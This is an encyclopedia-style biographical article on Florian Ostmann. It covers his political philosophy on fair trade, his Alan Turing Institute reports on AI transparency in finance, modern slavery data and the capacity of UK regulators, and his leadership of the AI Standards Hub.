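# Florian Ostmann: career and work on AI governance and standards

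## Education, early career and roles at the Alan Turing Institute

Florian Ostmann is a policy researcher who works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). He trained in political philosophy and public policy, and since early 2026 he has been a Distinguished Policy Fellow at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). Before that he spent several years at the Alan Turing Institute in London. According to LSE's page *Dr Florian Ostmann*, his last post at the Institute was Director of AI Governance and Regulatory Innovation, where he led its work on the AI Standards Hub, a UK initiative.

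### The Turing and its Public Policy Programme

The Alan Turing Institute, or "the Turing", is the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In May 2018 it set up a Public Policy Programme to do research with and for government. According to *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), the programme aimed to help governments innovate with data-intensive technologies and improve public services, and public funds paid for all of its research. The programme wrote much of its work for officials to use in their jobs. In 2019, with the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Government Digital Service, it published the UK government's official guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector. Between 2021 and 2023 the team expanded that guidance into eight workbooks, including *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024).

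Ostmann's part of the programme dealt with regulation and its alternatives, and his work there relies on a distinction between law, guidance and standards. Legislatures pass laws, which bind everyone within their scope, and courts or regulators can punish breaches. Regulators issue guidance to explain how they interpret the law and what they expect of firms. Guidance usually creates no new duties, but a firm that ignores it takes a risk because the same regulator will later judge its conduct. An AI standard is a published document, agreed within a recognised body, that sets out requirements or good practice for building, testing or managing AI systems. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the British Standards Institution (BSI) cannot legislate. Committees of experts, many of them from industry, draft standards and agree them by consensus,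 and organisations choose whether to follow them.

Equality law forbids a bank that uses AI to decide on loans from discriminating by race or sex. A regulator might issue guidance on what records the bank should keep to show that it has not discriminated, and a standard might set out a method for testing the model for bias. The distinction between law and standards is not always clear, because Parliament can write a standard into a statute and a customer can write one into a contract, which makes it binding in practice.

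### Political philosophy at University College London

The fullest list of Ostmann's degrees is in *Florian Ostmann*, a speaker page of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP): an MA in Legal and Political Theory and a PhD in Political Philosophy from University College London (UCL), and a Master in Public Policy from the Harvard Kennedy School. His dissertation was on fairness in trade, according to the Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics' *Report on Activities 2017-18*. His published biographies give neither its title nor the year of the doctorate.

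Ostmann set out a short version of his thinking on the subject in *Ethical trading as profit sharing*, a post he wrote for the blog Justice Everywhere as a doctoral candidate, before the blog relaunched in September 2015. Critics of world trade tend to complain that prices leave sellers poor, for example that a coffee grower cannot live on what the importer pays. Ostmann noted the usual reply, that the grower still gains from the sale and that it is not obvious why buying someone's coffee should make the buyer responsible for their general welfare. He set that dispute aside and asked how the two sides divide the gain. He argued that trade is a form of cooperation in which each side benefits only because the other takes part. There is normally a range of prices that both would accept, and the price they settle on determines how much each gains. He concluded that each owes the other a price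 that gives both a fair share.

This principle may not secure the grower a price that covers their needs, as the complaint about poverty would require, because there may be no such price in the range. But it goes further than that complaint by giving even a comfortably off supplier a claim on part of the importer's profit.

Readers pressed Ostmann in the comments on what a fair share would be, and he suggested dividing the surplus equally as one possibility. One reader raised an objection that an economist would probably raise, that competition shrinks the range of acceptable prices almost to nothing, because a coffee chain that finds Costa Rican growers too expensive can turn to Nicaraguan ones. The reader thought this objection ignored the market power of the big chains. Ostmann replied that one could measure the range by the price at which the buyer would stop making any profit, and disregard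 the next-best offer. He conceded that this was far from how business works. His reply preserves the principle only by ignoring competing offers, which give negotiators most of their bargaining power.

Another commenter, Lisa Herzog, asked how anyone would put the idea into practice. Ostmann answered that regulation could go a long way by shifting bargaining power, but might be inflexible and do unintended harm. He thought that profit sharing as a principle of corporate responsibility might be "a more targeted strategy", supported by consumer pressure, more transparency and product labels. This was a tentative remark in a comment thread about coffee and should not be given much weight, but he was already weighing binding rules against softer instruments. In his AI work, the softer kind is called non-regulatory governance, which means steering how people build and use AI by means other than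 binding law, such as standards, guidance and voluntary commitments.

Ostmann later applied the same idea of a fair split in *Sweatshops and Consumer Choices*, written with the philosopher Benjamin Ferguson (Ferguson and Ostmann 2018). They imagine a shopper, Alice, choosing between two identical T-shirts. One comes from an American factory with fair wages and costs $20, and the other comes from a Bangladeshi sweatshop and costs $5. If Alice buys the American shirt, she avoids relying on unfair wages but withholds demand from much poorer workers for whom the sweatshop may be the best job available. If she buys the cheap shirt, she supports those jobs but leaves the wages as they are. Ferguson and Ostmann argue that she should buy the cheap shirt and separately send the workers the difference between what they earned for it and a fair wage.

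They use a bargaining example to explain what could make a wage fair. Alice will pay at most $20 to have her snow cleared, and Bob will do it for no less than $10. Any price in between leaves both better off. If fairness means equal gains, the fair price is $15, at which each gains $5. A price of $25 would not help Bob, because Alice would not hire him. For this reason they reject theories that require a fair price to meet the worker's basic needs, whatever the buyer is willing to pay. They do not commit to the equal split. Their argument requires only that some account of this type is sound and that real sweatshop wages fall short of it.

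They consider the objection that the employer would take the money by cutting wages as the transfers came in. They accept that firms would capture part of it if many consumers joined, but they rely on evidence that few will. The proposal therefore works best when few people follow it. This isn't a problem for advice to a single shopper, but it limits the argument's use to a government or an industry.

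### Public health, Harvard and the turn to technology

Besides his work on trade, Ostmann wrote about the ethics of HIV treatment with Carla Saenz, a bioethicist at the Pan American Health Organization. Their article, *Separate Goals, Converging Priorities* (2013), appeared in the journal *Developing World Bioethics* and dealt with how to allocate HIV drugs when they are scarce. The drugs treat patients and also make them less likely to pass on the virus. Ostmann and Saenz argued that, on the evidence then available, treating the ill and slowing the epidemic called for the same allocation, so there was no need to choose between the two goals.

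Ostmann also worked for PAHO, which serves as the World Health Organization's regional office for the Americas. PAHO's *La formación ética en salud pública* (2026) recounts that the member states adopted a resolution in 2012, at about the time of the article, that called for ethical analysis in making and carrying out health policy. Ostmann's biographies mention PAHO only as a former employer, without dates or duties, so they don't show whether the job was connected with the article.

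According to the Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics, Ostmann came to Harvard's Kennedy School with a doctorate, wanting to add a knowledge of public policy to his philosophy. In 2017–18 he was one of the Center's eight graduate fellows, who met through the year to criticise one another's unfinished work. In its report, the Center called him "an unusual person for the graduate fellowship", since nearly all the others were still writing dissertations. In the autumn he presented a paper on taxing robots, an idea that Bill Gates had promoted. The tax would make up for the tax on wages that the state loses when machines replace workers. In the spring he presented a second paper, in which he tried to map the different ways that algorithms that aid or replace human decisions can treat people unfairly. Such algorithms can be unfair even though they treat identical cases more consistently than people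 do.

He pursued the same subject as a research associate at the Shorenstein Center on Media, Politics and Public Policy, a research centre within the Kennedy School. World Justice Project's *Florian Ostmann* describes his work there as research on fairness and transparency in algorithmic decision-making, with an emphasis on translating between statistics, computer science, philosophy and the law. Such translation is needed because a model can pass one field's test of fairness and fail another's. A statistician may call a model fair when its error rates are equal across groups, while a lawyer will ask whether it puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason. Ostmann also held that how much transparency to demand of a system depends on its purpose.

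He also worked as a consultant on autonomous vehicle policy, social impact measurement and responsible investing. The biographies give details only for the investing work, which focused on the risk of modern slavery, a topic he returned to at the Turing in a commissioned study. They name no clients and list his early jobs without dates and in varying order, so the sequence of PAHO, the consulting and the Shorenstein Center is uncertain.

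### Posts at the Turing

When the Safra Center wrote its report in 2018, Ostmann was looking for a job in the technology industry, but he went to the Alan Turing Institute, a public research institute, instead. His biographies don't give the exact date, but the World Justice Project page, whose portrait of him is stored in a web folder for 2019, already describes him as a Policy Fellow in the Public Policy Programme. He probably joined within the programme's first year and a half.

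*Dr Florian Ostmann*, an undated author page of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms in the UK, describes him as leading the "policy theme" within the programme. The page accompanies an article from a year-long project on AI transparency that the FCA and the Turing ran together. He may have taken on the theme after his time as Policy Fellow or held both titles at once.

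By 2023 he was Head of AI Governance and Regulatory Innovation, according to OECD's *Florian Ostmann*, a speaker page for a conference that year, and SCAI's *Florian Ostmann* (2023), a biography dated 4 December on a Singapore government site. The job covered regulation, non-regulatory governance and regulators' own use of AI, and included the AI Standards Hub.

Ostmann most likely went from Head to Director in 2024. The earliest known page to list him as Director is UN Global Compact's *Dr. Florian Ostmann*, written for a summit that year. The IAPP page for another 2024 event still lists him as Head, as does his entry on the OECD's AI policy site. Conference organisers reuse old biographies, so the exact month is uncertain. The subject of his work does not appear to have changed with the title, since descriptions from before and after are almost the same. He was still Director when he left,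 as LSE (2026) confirmed when it announced his appointment.

Several colleagues from the programme appear repeatedly in his work. Helen Margetts, a political scientist, was its founding director, and Cosmina Dorobantu ran it with her. David Leslie led its ethics research and wrote the 2019 guide for the public sector. Mhairi Aitken, a sociologist, was an ethics fellow and wrote with Ostmann on how regulators should prepare for AI. Chris Thomas, a senior research associate, led a project on the same question and regularly advised UK regulators. He moved to LSE with Ostmann.

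### Advisory roles

Alongside his employment, Ostmann is a member of the Network of Experts on AI at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that compares and coordinates economic policy. The network advises the OECD on technical and policy questions about AI. The OECD site's page *Florian Ostmann* lists him in the network's Expert Group on AI Incidents, which works on common ways to define and report cases where AI systems cause harm. He also belongs to a working group on "Resilient Governance and Regulation" at the World Economic Forum, the organisation behind the annual Davos meeting. The group is part of the AI Governance Alliance, through which the Forum brings companies, governments and researchers together on AI policy.

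According to LSE, Ostmann also formerly served on the committee of the Data Science Section of the Royal Statistical Society, the UK's professional body for statisticians, and on the Law Committee of the Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The initiative drew up ethical recommendations for the design of such systems. IEEE is both a professional association for engineers and a standards body. Ostmann was already on the Law Committee when the World Justice Project described him as a Policy Fellow, which makes it his earliest known tie to the organisations that write standards.

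## Research on AI for regulators and government

Ostmann did much of his research at the Turing on commission. In 2021 and 2022 he co-wrote a report on AI in finance for the FCA, a study of modern slavery data for a research centre, and a report on whether UK regulators could cope with AI for the Office for AI, then the government's AI policy unit. The UK has no single AI regulator, and successive governments have left each existing regulator to deal with AI in its own field. The FCA, for example, oversees banks' use of AI as part of overseeing their conduct. This arrangement works only if regulators can find out what companies' systems do and have staff who can understand that information.

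### AI in financial services

In *The future of regulation*, a speech at a Turing conference on 16 July 2019, Christopher Woolard of the FCA announced that the regulator would study the transparency of AI with the Institute. Woolard considered the current rules sufficient "for now", since financial firms still used AI mainly in the back office. But a lender that refuses someone a mortgage must be able to explain why, and complex machine learning models do not automatically produce reasons for their outputs. The lender could use a simpler model that people can understand, though it might be less accurate. Woolard left open whether accuracy or explanation should come first.

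On 19 February 2020, the FCA announced a year-long collaboration, according to the law firm CMS's *Regulators continue to scrutinise AI* (2020). FStech's *FCA proposes AI transparency framework* attributes an article on the FCA's website to Ostmann and the FCA's Henrike Mueller. The article, a first outline, proposed that a firm draw up a "transparency matrix" for each use of AI, with types of information along one side and the people who might want them along the other. For each pairing, the firm would then ask why that person would want that information.

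The full report, *AI in financial services*, followed in June 2021. In it, Ostmann and Dorobantu (2021) set out to explain how AI could help or harm customers and markets, and what part transparency should play. They drew on existing research and six workshops with people from the industry. The 2020 article had also promised workshops with civil society, but the report's acknowledgements mention only industry representatives.

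Ostmann and Dorobantu traced the risks of AI to four sources of difficulty:

- **Data quality.** Faults in large or unfamiliar datasets are hard to spot. A lender that collects social media posts, for instance, cannot easily tell whether the people who post resemble the people who borrow.
- **Opaque models.** Some models are so complex that even experts cannot trace how the inputs produce the result. Others are readable but make little intuitive sense. A customer who switches from an upmarket supermarket to a discount one may be managing money well or running out of it, and a model could treat the switch as either.
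- **Complex supply chains.** A bank may buy its data, its model or the whole service from outside, and the supplier may treat the code as a trade secret.
- **Scale of effects.** Software handles far more cases than any employee, and when many firms buy from one supplier, a single fault can reach all their customers.

They added that none of these difficulties is unique to AI or to finance. They also warned that a system can be unfair without breaking the law, for example if it marks down loan applicants for spelling mistakes. Ostmann's second paper at Harvard was on a similar subject.

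The report's main original contribution is its account of transparency. *System transparency* means access to a system's logic: the inputs it uses, how it turns them into a result, and which inputs would have produced a different result. *Process transparency* means access to information about the system's design, development and deployment, such as the data used, the tests run and who is responsible for it.

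A refused loan shows why people need both kinds of information. Ostmann and Dorobantu use a deliberately simple model in which a credit score equals 200 plus half the applicant's weekly income in pounds. If a bank requires a score of at least 600 and its records put an applicant's income at £600 a week, she scores 500 and the bank refuses her. She can work out from the formula that she would need £800 a week. But if she already earns £800 and the bank has misread her account, the refusal is wrong even though the bank applied the formula correctly. She can discover the error only if she learns what income figure the bank used, which is process information.

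| Who needs to know | System transparency | Process transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Income determines the score, and £800 a week would have been enough | The income figure the bank used, its source, and how to challenge it |
| Bank | The whole formula, so that staff can answer questions and avoid counting income twice | The quality of the data, the test results, the supplier's part in the work, and who oversees the system |
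| Regulator | Whether the inputs and their weights could lead to unlawful discrimination | Evidence that the bank tested for discrimination, checked its data and made someone accountable |

Real credit models are harder to understand than this one. Analysts can probe an opaque model by changing its inputs and watching the output, or by building a simpler model that imitates it. Ostmann and Dorobantu thought these methods were reliable for telling a customer what change would have altered the decision, but often gave an incomplete account of how the model works. A bank could therefore correctly explain a decision to a customer without understanding its model well enough to vouch for it.

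They answered Woolard's question by saying that the conflict between accuracy and explanation is often smaller than people assume, because in many settings a readable model performs as well as an opaque one. Where the two do conflict, they thought it might be better to accept some loss of accuracy. They also acknowledged that firms sometimes have good reason to withhold information. For example, a bank that published how its fraud detection works would help fraudsters evade it, though this doesn't justify withholding the information from the regulator.

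The report lists what people might need to know about uses of AI, but it makes no recommendations to the FCA, including on what banks should have to disclose. Ostmann and Dorobantu left it to later work to decide what transparency should look like for particular uses of AI and to judge whether existing rules were adequate.

### Data on modern slavery for investors

Ostmann's other report of June 2021 dealt with a similar lack of information among investors who want to know whether the companies they own have links to forced labour or human trafficking. He had worked on this risk before as a consultant. The Modern Slavery and Human Rights Policy and Evidence Centre (Modern Slavery PEC) commissioned the study from the Turing and the Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law. *Data for investor action on modern slavery* (Ostmann, Harris and colleagues, 2021) examines what investors need to know and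 how data could help them find out. The team did desk research and consulted more than 70 experts through interviews and two roundtables.

They found that investors have to judge how much the issue matters to a company and how well the company manages it. For a clothing firm, an investor would first look at the risk of forced labour among its suppliers, and perhaps at what a scandal would cost the firm. The investor would then need a standard of good conduct and some way to measure the firm against it.

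The team sorted the available data into four categories. Two give background, covering evidence of where modern slavery occurs and the laws and expectations that companies face. The other two concern individual companies, with one for what a company discloses about itself and one for what independent sources such as auditors, ratings agencies and campaigners report. All four have gaps because the people responsible for modern slavery hide it. Sources also define it differently, and some charge for access or make useful facts hard to find in long documents. Specialist ratings examine a few prominent companies in depth, while general ratings of companies' social and environmental record cover many more but may offer only a summary score.

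Ostmann and colleagues saw four promising uses of data science. Software could read company statements and news reports in bulk and across languages. Statistical models could estimate the likely situation at a company that discloses little. Analysts could combine sources and check them against one another, and better models could estimate how common slavery is in an industry or supply chain. They did not build or test a tool. Cross-checking looks the most dependable use, because it compares a company's account of itself with evidence the company doesn't control. Software that reads only company statements may favour companies that write them well, and estimates for companies that disclose little could penalise a careful firm for its industry's record.

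Their five recommendations were to persuade more investors to take up the issue, pay for tools that meet investors' needs, pursue the neglected methods, avoid duplicated effort, and make data easier to use and combine. Most of these relied on voluntary action by investors, charities and data providers. But the team also suggested that government could set the structure and format of the modern slavery statements that companies publish under UK law, which would make them easier to compare.

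*Can AI help address modern slavery in supply chains* (Johnstone, 2023) described an event on machine learning at which the Modern Slavery PEC returned to the subject. At a roundtable reported by the United Nations University (2023), Dan Neale of the Church Commissioners for England pointed out that a private equity firm and a pension fund often need different data. That makes it harder to design a single tool for all investors, although Ostmann and colleagues had proposed letting users set their own criteria.

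### Whether regulators were ready

*Common regulatory capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Office for AI, examined how regulators could meet the demands of AI and whether they needed shared structures to do it. The finance report had left a similar question open. Ostmann and his five co-authors interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and sectors. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) convened a working group of regulators, which commented throughout.

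The team also designed a survey to track the readiness of every UK regulator. According to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they found that nobody had a complete list of regulators, so they compiled their own. It ranged from the Bank of England to the Farriers Registration Council, which regulates horseshoeing. They piloted the survey alongside the interviews. The findings therefore reflect what some officials told them and do not measure readiness across all regulators.

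Aitken and colleagues distinguished the regulation of AI from the use of AI for regulation. The FCA does the first when it examines a bank's lending model, while a food safety authority does the second when it uses AI to scan social media for signs of food poisoning at particular restaurants. The team wanted one strategy for both because they require many of the same skills. They also argued that, to be credible, a regulator that tells firms how to use AI responsibly should be able to do so itself.

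Officials reported serious gaps in both areas. They lacked skills, money and ways to coordinate, and they struggled to recruit and keep specialists. They also had no vocabulary for AI that was shared across regulators. Many blamed a lack of strong senior leadership in their own organisations. Coordination mattered because one company's use of AI can fall under several regulators, and each may assume that another is dealing with it.

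The team considered several ways to share capacity. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the regulators unanimously opposed a single AI regulator for the whole economy. They also disliked the idea of a coordinating unit inside government, which could threaten their independence, and they thought existing forums were too limited. They preferred a neutral research organisation where they could talk openly. Aitken and colleagues therefore proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub, which regulators could join voluntarily. It would map risks and gaps in the rules, train staff, build shared tools and pool experts. France already had a similar body, PEReN, a state centre that lends data science skills to regulators of digital platforms.

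The hub was to be based at a politically independent centre of excellence in AI with links to researchers in many disciplines. The Turing fits that description, so it stood to gain from its own recommendation. Gilbert + Tobin criticised the proposals as "modestly incremental" compared with the problems the team had described, and thought that questions of this size also needed ministers' attention.

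### What the government did next

In March 2023 the UK government published a White Paper, a formal statement of proposed policy, which confirmed that it would rely on existing regulators. The government reasoned that the risks of AI depend on how it is used. For example, a chatbot that summarises an article poses different dangers from one that gives medical advice. Ministers set out five principles, on safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress, and asked regulators to apply them without any new law. Central teams would watch for risks and help regulators coordinate.

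The White Paper cited the capacity report, as Chris Thomas and Alex Krook of the Turing noted in a 2024 post, *What does the government's white paper consultation response mean*. Ministers accepted the need for central support but decided to provide it from within government, at least at first, which the regulators had told the team they did not want. In February 2024 the government added £10 million to help regulators develop expertise and tools, and asked the most important regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. Thomas and Krook welcomed the money but said regulators would need more. Shared equally among the UK's roughly 95 regulators, the £10 million would come to about £105,000 each.

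Thomas also led the Turing's later project on regulators' readiness. In their post, he and Krook described work to update the capacity research, create a self-assessment tool for regulators and look more closely at large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. *The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool* appears to be the result. Staff can use it to rate their organisation broadly, by stage of the regulatory process or by individual activity, to identify where it falls short. This helps a regulator make a precise case for more staff or money.

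The government that took office in 2024 promised to legislate on the development of the most advanced AI but had not done so a year later, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). Regulators have meanwhile extended some of their joint work. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the FCA, the ICO and two other large regulators, ran a pilot advice service for firms called the AI and Digital Hub. It has since launched a Thematic Innovation Hub and is preparing a shared library of rules, according to its *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation*. These services help companies deal with regulators, whereas the hub that Aitken and colleagues proposed would have helped the regulators themselves, including small ones outside the forum. Helen Margetts, who co-wrote that proposal, was still asking government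 to develop "common capacity" when the Oxford Internet Institute publicised recommendations for the promised bill in *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*.

### Closeness to government

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar at the University of Bristol, suggested in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do* (2023) that the Turing's links to the policy had affected its judgement of the White Paper. He observed that the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Royal Statistical Society and the Public Law Project had all criticised the White Paper's lack of ambition to some degree, while "think tanks closely linked to the development of the policy", such as the Turing, had been more positive, "as could be expected". He made the remark in passing and offered no further evidence for it. He himself objected that ministers had admitted there were gaps between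 regulators' remits but had created no body or law to close them.

The Office for AI had paid for the capacity report, and the government had then cited it in the policy that the Turing was judging. In October 2023, Ostmann told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he shared the Turing's view and "broadly welcomed" the approach (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He reasoned that existing law already applied to AI and that existing regulators were often best placed to write any new rules, because they knew the context.

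In the same session, however, he called the approach demanding and listed what it lacked. Some regulators could not make rules or compel companies to hand over information, and others had to go to court to enforce anything. Regulators also found it hard to share the results of investigations with one another, which he thought Parliament could fix fairly easily. Another gap arose from the supply chains described in his finance report. The FCA can hold a bank responsible for a chatbot, but its powers often do not extend to the company that built the underlying model, and the bank may be unable to find out how that company trained it. He suggested at least requiring developers to disclose such information. He also reminded the committee that regulators wanted the central function to be independent, contrary to the government's plan.

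The Turing's findings support the critics on regulators' capacity. In *Response to the UK's March 2023 White Paper* (2023), Charlesworth, Fotheringham and colleagues, including Sanchez-Graells, criticised the government for offering no adequate way to close the gap in regulators' digital skills. Aitken and colleagues had documented that gap a year earlier in government-funded research. The critics and the Turing researchers disagreed about the remedy. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) called for clearer legal rights and new institutions, while Ostmann and his colleagues mostly looked for ways to make the existing system work.

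The government's influence is easier to see in the questions the Turing took on than in its answers. The FCA's report did not assess the FCA's own rules, and the Office for AI's report examined how regulators could prepare for a task that ministers were already inclined to give them. The capacity team's evidence against a single AI regulator also came from interviews with existing regulators, which would have had to give up some of their powers to it.

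## The AI Standards Hub and his case for standards

In 2022, the Turing was setting up the AI Standards Hub while its researchers studied regulators for the Office for AI. Ostmann led the Turing's work on the Hub, a website with a programme of events, training and research. The Hub helps people find AI standards, use them and take part in writing them, but it does not publish its own.

### How the Hub came about

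The Hub was part of the National AI Strategy, the UK government's ten-year plan of 2021. On 12 January 2022, ministers announced in *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence* that the Turing would lead a pilot, supported by BSI and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the country's measurement standards. Chris Philp, the technology minister, wanted the UK "to lead the world in developing AI standards", and the announcement linked the Hub to jobs and investment after the UK left the European Union.

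Before opening the Hub, the partners held six roundtables with AI developers, large companies that buy AI, start-ups, regulators, civil society and consumer groups, and people who already worked with standards bodies. They also surveyed more than 300 interested people. According to the Hub's launch post, most of those consulted considered standards highly relevant to their goals but had very little experience with them. Every group rated the importance of standards higher than how much thought it had given them.

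The Hub opened on 12 October 2022 with an event attended by 108 people in person and 916 online, according to *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023). The government provided about £1.3 million for a six-month pilot, and the partners contributed staff and other resources.

The Turing coordinated the partnership, dealt with the government on its behalf and contributed research on AI's effects on society. BSI, which represents the UK at ISO, contributed its knowledge of how committees draft standards. NPL worked on measurement, including how much confidence to place in an AI system's results. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which took over responsibility for the Hub during the pilot, gave it strategic direction and promoted it to other departments. The Hub's website now also lists the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which checks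 the competence of organisations that test and certify products.

Since the Turing was the lead partner, Ostmann was probably close to most of the main decisions, but accounts of the pilot describe what each organisation did and don't show which decisions were his.

### What the Hub offers

The AI Standards Hub divides its work into four "pillars". The first is an observatory, whose main component is a searchable database of standards in force or in preparation. The second is a community, which meets at workshops and in online forums. The third is training in how standards bodies work and in good AI practice. The fourth is research on where standards are missing and how they fit with other ways of governing AI.

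Suppose a small disability charity worries that software for screening video interviews marks down applicants with speech impairments. It could search the database for standards on bias and sort them by stage of development. It can press employers to follow a published standard, and may still be able to change the text of a draft. To do that, the charity could create an account to follow the draft, take an online module on how committees work, and attend a workshop, such as the one the Hub ran during the pilot to gather ideas for an international standard on transparency and explainability.

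When the draft opens for comment, the Hub directs the charity to BSI's website, where it can read the text and propose a change. BSI's committee then decides whether to include the change in the UK's position. The UK has one vote among many at ISO, so a good suggestion can fail at either stage. During the pilot, the Hub recommended that users comment on four drafts, and users clicked through to BSI's drafts 793 times. Taylor and colleagues do not report how many users then commented, or whether any comment changed a standard.

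The charity might also have to pay to read the finished text. ISO and its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), fund themselves partly by selling standards, and most of theirs are behind a paywall, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out. Users can learn from the database that a standard exists and what it covers, but they still have to pay to read the paywalled ones.

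The research was partly for regulators. In *AI Standards Hub research update*, Thomas described a project to identify standards that could help them apply the White Paper's five principles. For each standard, his team recorded whether it was directly relevant to a principle, whether it helped or hindered that principle, how fully it covered the principle, and whether it set requirements or only made recommendations. A standard that requires transparency, for instance, may help accountability but conflict with security. Thomas noted that regulators still knew little about the standards available to them.

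### The evaluation of the pilot

DSIT commissioned the consultancy Oxford Information Labs to evaluate the pilot. In July 2023 the consultants, Taylor and colleagues, judged it "widely successful". They used a survey of users, 16 interviews, a questionnaire for the partners and DSIT, and the partners' monitoring reports. DSIT, which had funded the Hub, ran the survey and interviews itself.

The evaluators' summary gives most prominence to the finding that nearly 70% of respondents agreed that the Hub was already helping the UK's AI community to influence and engage with standards. The Hub had 869 user accounts, and 29 people answered the survey. Of the 25 who answered this question, 17 (68%) agreed. If three of those 17 had answered differently, the figure would have been 56%. The evaluators also appear to have counted any score from 6 to 10 on a ten-point scale as agreement, so some of the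 17 may have agreed only weakly.

The other results were similar. The Hub's resources met the expectations of 61% of the 28 people who answered that question. A larger share, 82.4%, called the Hub a good place to collaborate and share knowledge, which is probably 14 people out of 17, given the survey's size. The report gives two different figures, 67% and 56%, for agreement that the Hub was giving the UK an internationally recognised voice, and its summary uses the higher one.

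Taylor and colleagues warned readers to treat the percentages with caution, because the sample was small and people who had lost interest in the Hub were less likely to reply. A survey like this is useful for learning what engaged users value and want next, but it cannot show what the typical account holder thought, or whether the Hub changed who writes standards or what the standards require. One way to find out whether it had such an effect would be to count the charities and small firms on BSI's AI committees before and after the pilot. Most interviewees said it was too early to judge whether more organisations were adopting standards.

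The evidence of interest among regulators is firmer. The Hub's forum for regulators grew from 21 participants to 71, representing 25 regulatory bodies. These figures measure only attendance, but they don't depend on who chose to fill in a survey.

Users wanted more material for non-specialists, guidance for particular industries and practical help with applying standards. Many knew little about the Hub's international work or its influence on government. The partners said they needed to reach more small firms and civil society organisations.

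Funding for only six months had made it hard for the partners to plan, and they hoped DSIT would keep contributing. DSIT wanted them to find a wider range of funders and avoid relying on government. This could be a problem for a body trying to widen participation, because the organisations best able to pay are the large companies that already help write standards. The partners credited DSIT's involvement with helping others see the Hub as commercially neutral.

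### The summits in London and Glasgow

By 2025 the Turing was describing the Hub's purpose differently from the ministers who had announced it. Its entry for that year's AI Action Summit, in the Paris Peace Forum's *AI Standards Hub* (2025), stresses participation by civil society, expertise in human rights and closer collaboration between the global north and south, and does not mention British leadership.

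The Hub held its first Global Summit in London on 17 and 18 March 2025, with the OECD, the UN human rights office and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups. According to the programme (AI Standards Hub, 2025), Ostmann helped open the event and gave a talk on the Hub's mission and activities. He also joined a panel on how countries use standards in regulating AI, with speakers from the EU's AI Office, the OECD and the Korea Development Institute.

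The second day covered foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The organisers wanted people who work on AI safety and people who write standards to cooperate more closely. Ostmann was on a panel with Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Marta Ziosi of the University of Oxford, and speakers from Japan's AI Safety Institute and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

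Despite this contact with safety researchers, Ostmann does not seem to have taken a public position on catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI. When he listed AI's implications for human rights at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in December 2024, he named privacy, physical safety, discrimination, due process in legal and administrative decisions, and surveillance.

Ostmann had moved to LSE by the time he spoke at the second summit, in Glasgow on 16 and 17 March 2026. Chris Nathan represented the Turing in the opening welcome. According to the AI Standards Hub (2026), Ostmann's panel discussed what AI regulation cannot do, or is not best placed to do, and how standards and other tools might help.

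### What standards can do, and how they relate to law

Ostmann and Chris Thomas wrote about the uses of standards in *Enabling AI Governance and Innovation through Standards*, an article that UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, published in March 2024. They sorted standards into five types by purpose, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* later used the same scheme to discuss standards for advanced AI. For software that ranks job applicants, the five types might work as follows:

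| Type of standard | What it could settle for hiring software |
|---|---|
| Foundational and terminology | What "bias" means, so that the seller and the employer use the word in the same way |
| Process and management | Who in the company is responsible for the software, and how often they review its risks |
| Measurement | How to calculate the difference in success rates between groups of applicants |
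| Product testing and performance | Which tests the software should go through, and what counts as a pass |
| Interface and networking | How the software exchanges data with the employer's other systems |

Work on these types has advanced at different speeds. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* found in 2024 that standards bodies had begun mainly with terminology and then turned to management, while measurement, testing and interfaces needed more work. An employer might therefore be able to follow a standard for managing bias before experts have agreed on how to measure it. At the Glasgow summit, Luis Aranda of the OECD complained that standards describe good AI without explaining how to measure it.

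Ostmann sees standards partly as a way of putting law into practice. In Digital Watch's *Open Forum #44 Building Trust with Technical Standards and Human Rights* (2024), a transcript of an Internet Governance Forum session, he cited the EU's AI Act as an example of a direct link between the two. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as human oversight, and European standards bodies work out the detail. A company that follows these "harmonised" standards can presume that it meets the requirements they cover. It may choose another route, but must then show for itself that it complies.

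In *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, a report on the Glasgow summit for the IAPP, White quotes Ostmann as saying that standards help companies comply with regulation and also perform "functions that regulation can't perform". Shared definitions are a plausible example, since companies in different countries can adopt the same vocabulary even where their laws differ. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Fragmented Landscape Is No Excuse for Global Companies* is about the lack of common global standards. It is part of a series for which the magazine consults a panel of experts on responsible AI, of which Ostmann has been a member.

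One objection to relying on standards is that they take too long. Committees have to reach consensus, and ISO and IEC typically revise a standard only every five years, although a committee can start sooner. At the time of the Glasgow summit, some organisations in the EU complained that they could not comply properly with the AI Act because the promised standards were not ready. David Bell, BSI's director of standards policy, accepted that AI was straining the system and said that "the way we work going forward has got to change".

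Legislation can be slow too, as the UK's long-promised AI bill shows, so delays in writing standards are not in themselves a reason to prefer law. But they are a serious problem when a law relies on standards, because companies may have to meet its requirements before they have the detail they need.

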